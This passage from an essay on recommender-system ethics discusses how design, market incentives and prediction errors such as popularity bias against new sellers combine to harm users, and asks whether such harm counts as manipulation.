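One could object that design, deployment and competition are a single chain of events. Advertisers pay for attention, so a company rewards its software for holding attention, and the software learns what holds it. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* points out that structural risks overlap with accidents and misuse, and that a category defined by how much structure matters would have vague boundaries.

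The philosophical idea of a level of abstraction makes this objection more precise. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, compare it to how a buyer, an architect and a plumber look at the same house. Each notices some things and ignores others, and none is wrong. The choice of level still matters, because someone who looks only at the experience of a dating app's user could miss the company's reason to recommend slightly worse matches. A perfect match is the best possible result for the user, but it may lose the company a customer.

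The objection is right that the causes combine, so it is pointless to ask how much of the harm each one contributes. Suppose a chatbot recommends payday loans only if a lender tells it to and the developer has trained it to comply. Either removing the instruction or changing the training would prevent all of the harm, so each cause accounts for 100% of it and the shares add up to 200%.

The buyer and the plumber can both be right about the house, but people who blame Facebook's objective and people who blame the market make different predictions about what would happen if Facebook changed only its objective. It also helps to know who could have prevented the harm. In this example, both the lender and the developer could have, so a regulator can choose whichever is easier to supervise. That may be the developers, if there are only a few of them and thousands of lenders.

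### Harm without a conflict of interests

A recommender can harm users even when its owner wants to serve them well. In *Recommender Systems and Supplier Competition on Platforms*, Fletcher, Ormosi and Savani (2023) consider a platform that tries to show each user the most suitable items. It has to guess from incomplete data, and it has more data about popular items and established sellers. Suppose a new potter sells better and cheaper bowls than a famous firm. Nobody has rated her bowls, so the recommender rarely shows them, and few people buy or rate them. Buyers then pay more for worse bowls, although the platform didn't intend this. Over time, such biases could raise prices, reduce variety and keep new sellers out.

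Fletcher and colleagues argue from first principles and do not measure these effects. The evidence they cite on variety is mixed. In an experiment on Spotify, recommendations narrowed the range of podcasts each person listened to but widened the range across all listeners.

If they are right, this kind of harm comes from the nature of prediction, so changing the market or the operator's instructions will not remove it, and a better objective will not help much while the data are missing. But it is not manipulation on most accounts. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum hold that manipulation requires exploiting a weakness, and Klenk holds that it requires indifference to the person's reasons. The platform neither exploits a weakness in the buyer nor is indifferent to her reasons for buying a bowl. The well-meaning platform in Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model is a harder case, because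 it mistakes a user's impulses for her wishes and so feeds a weakness that it does not know about.

A company whose interests match its users' has good reason to correct such mistakes once it discovers them. It could show the new potter's bowls to some buyers at random, or ask people whether they are glad they stayed. A company that profits from the mistake has a reason to leave it uncorrected, much as Zuckerberg would not extend a fix for false content if it reduced engagement too much.
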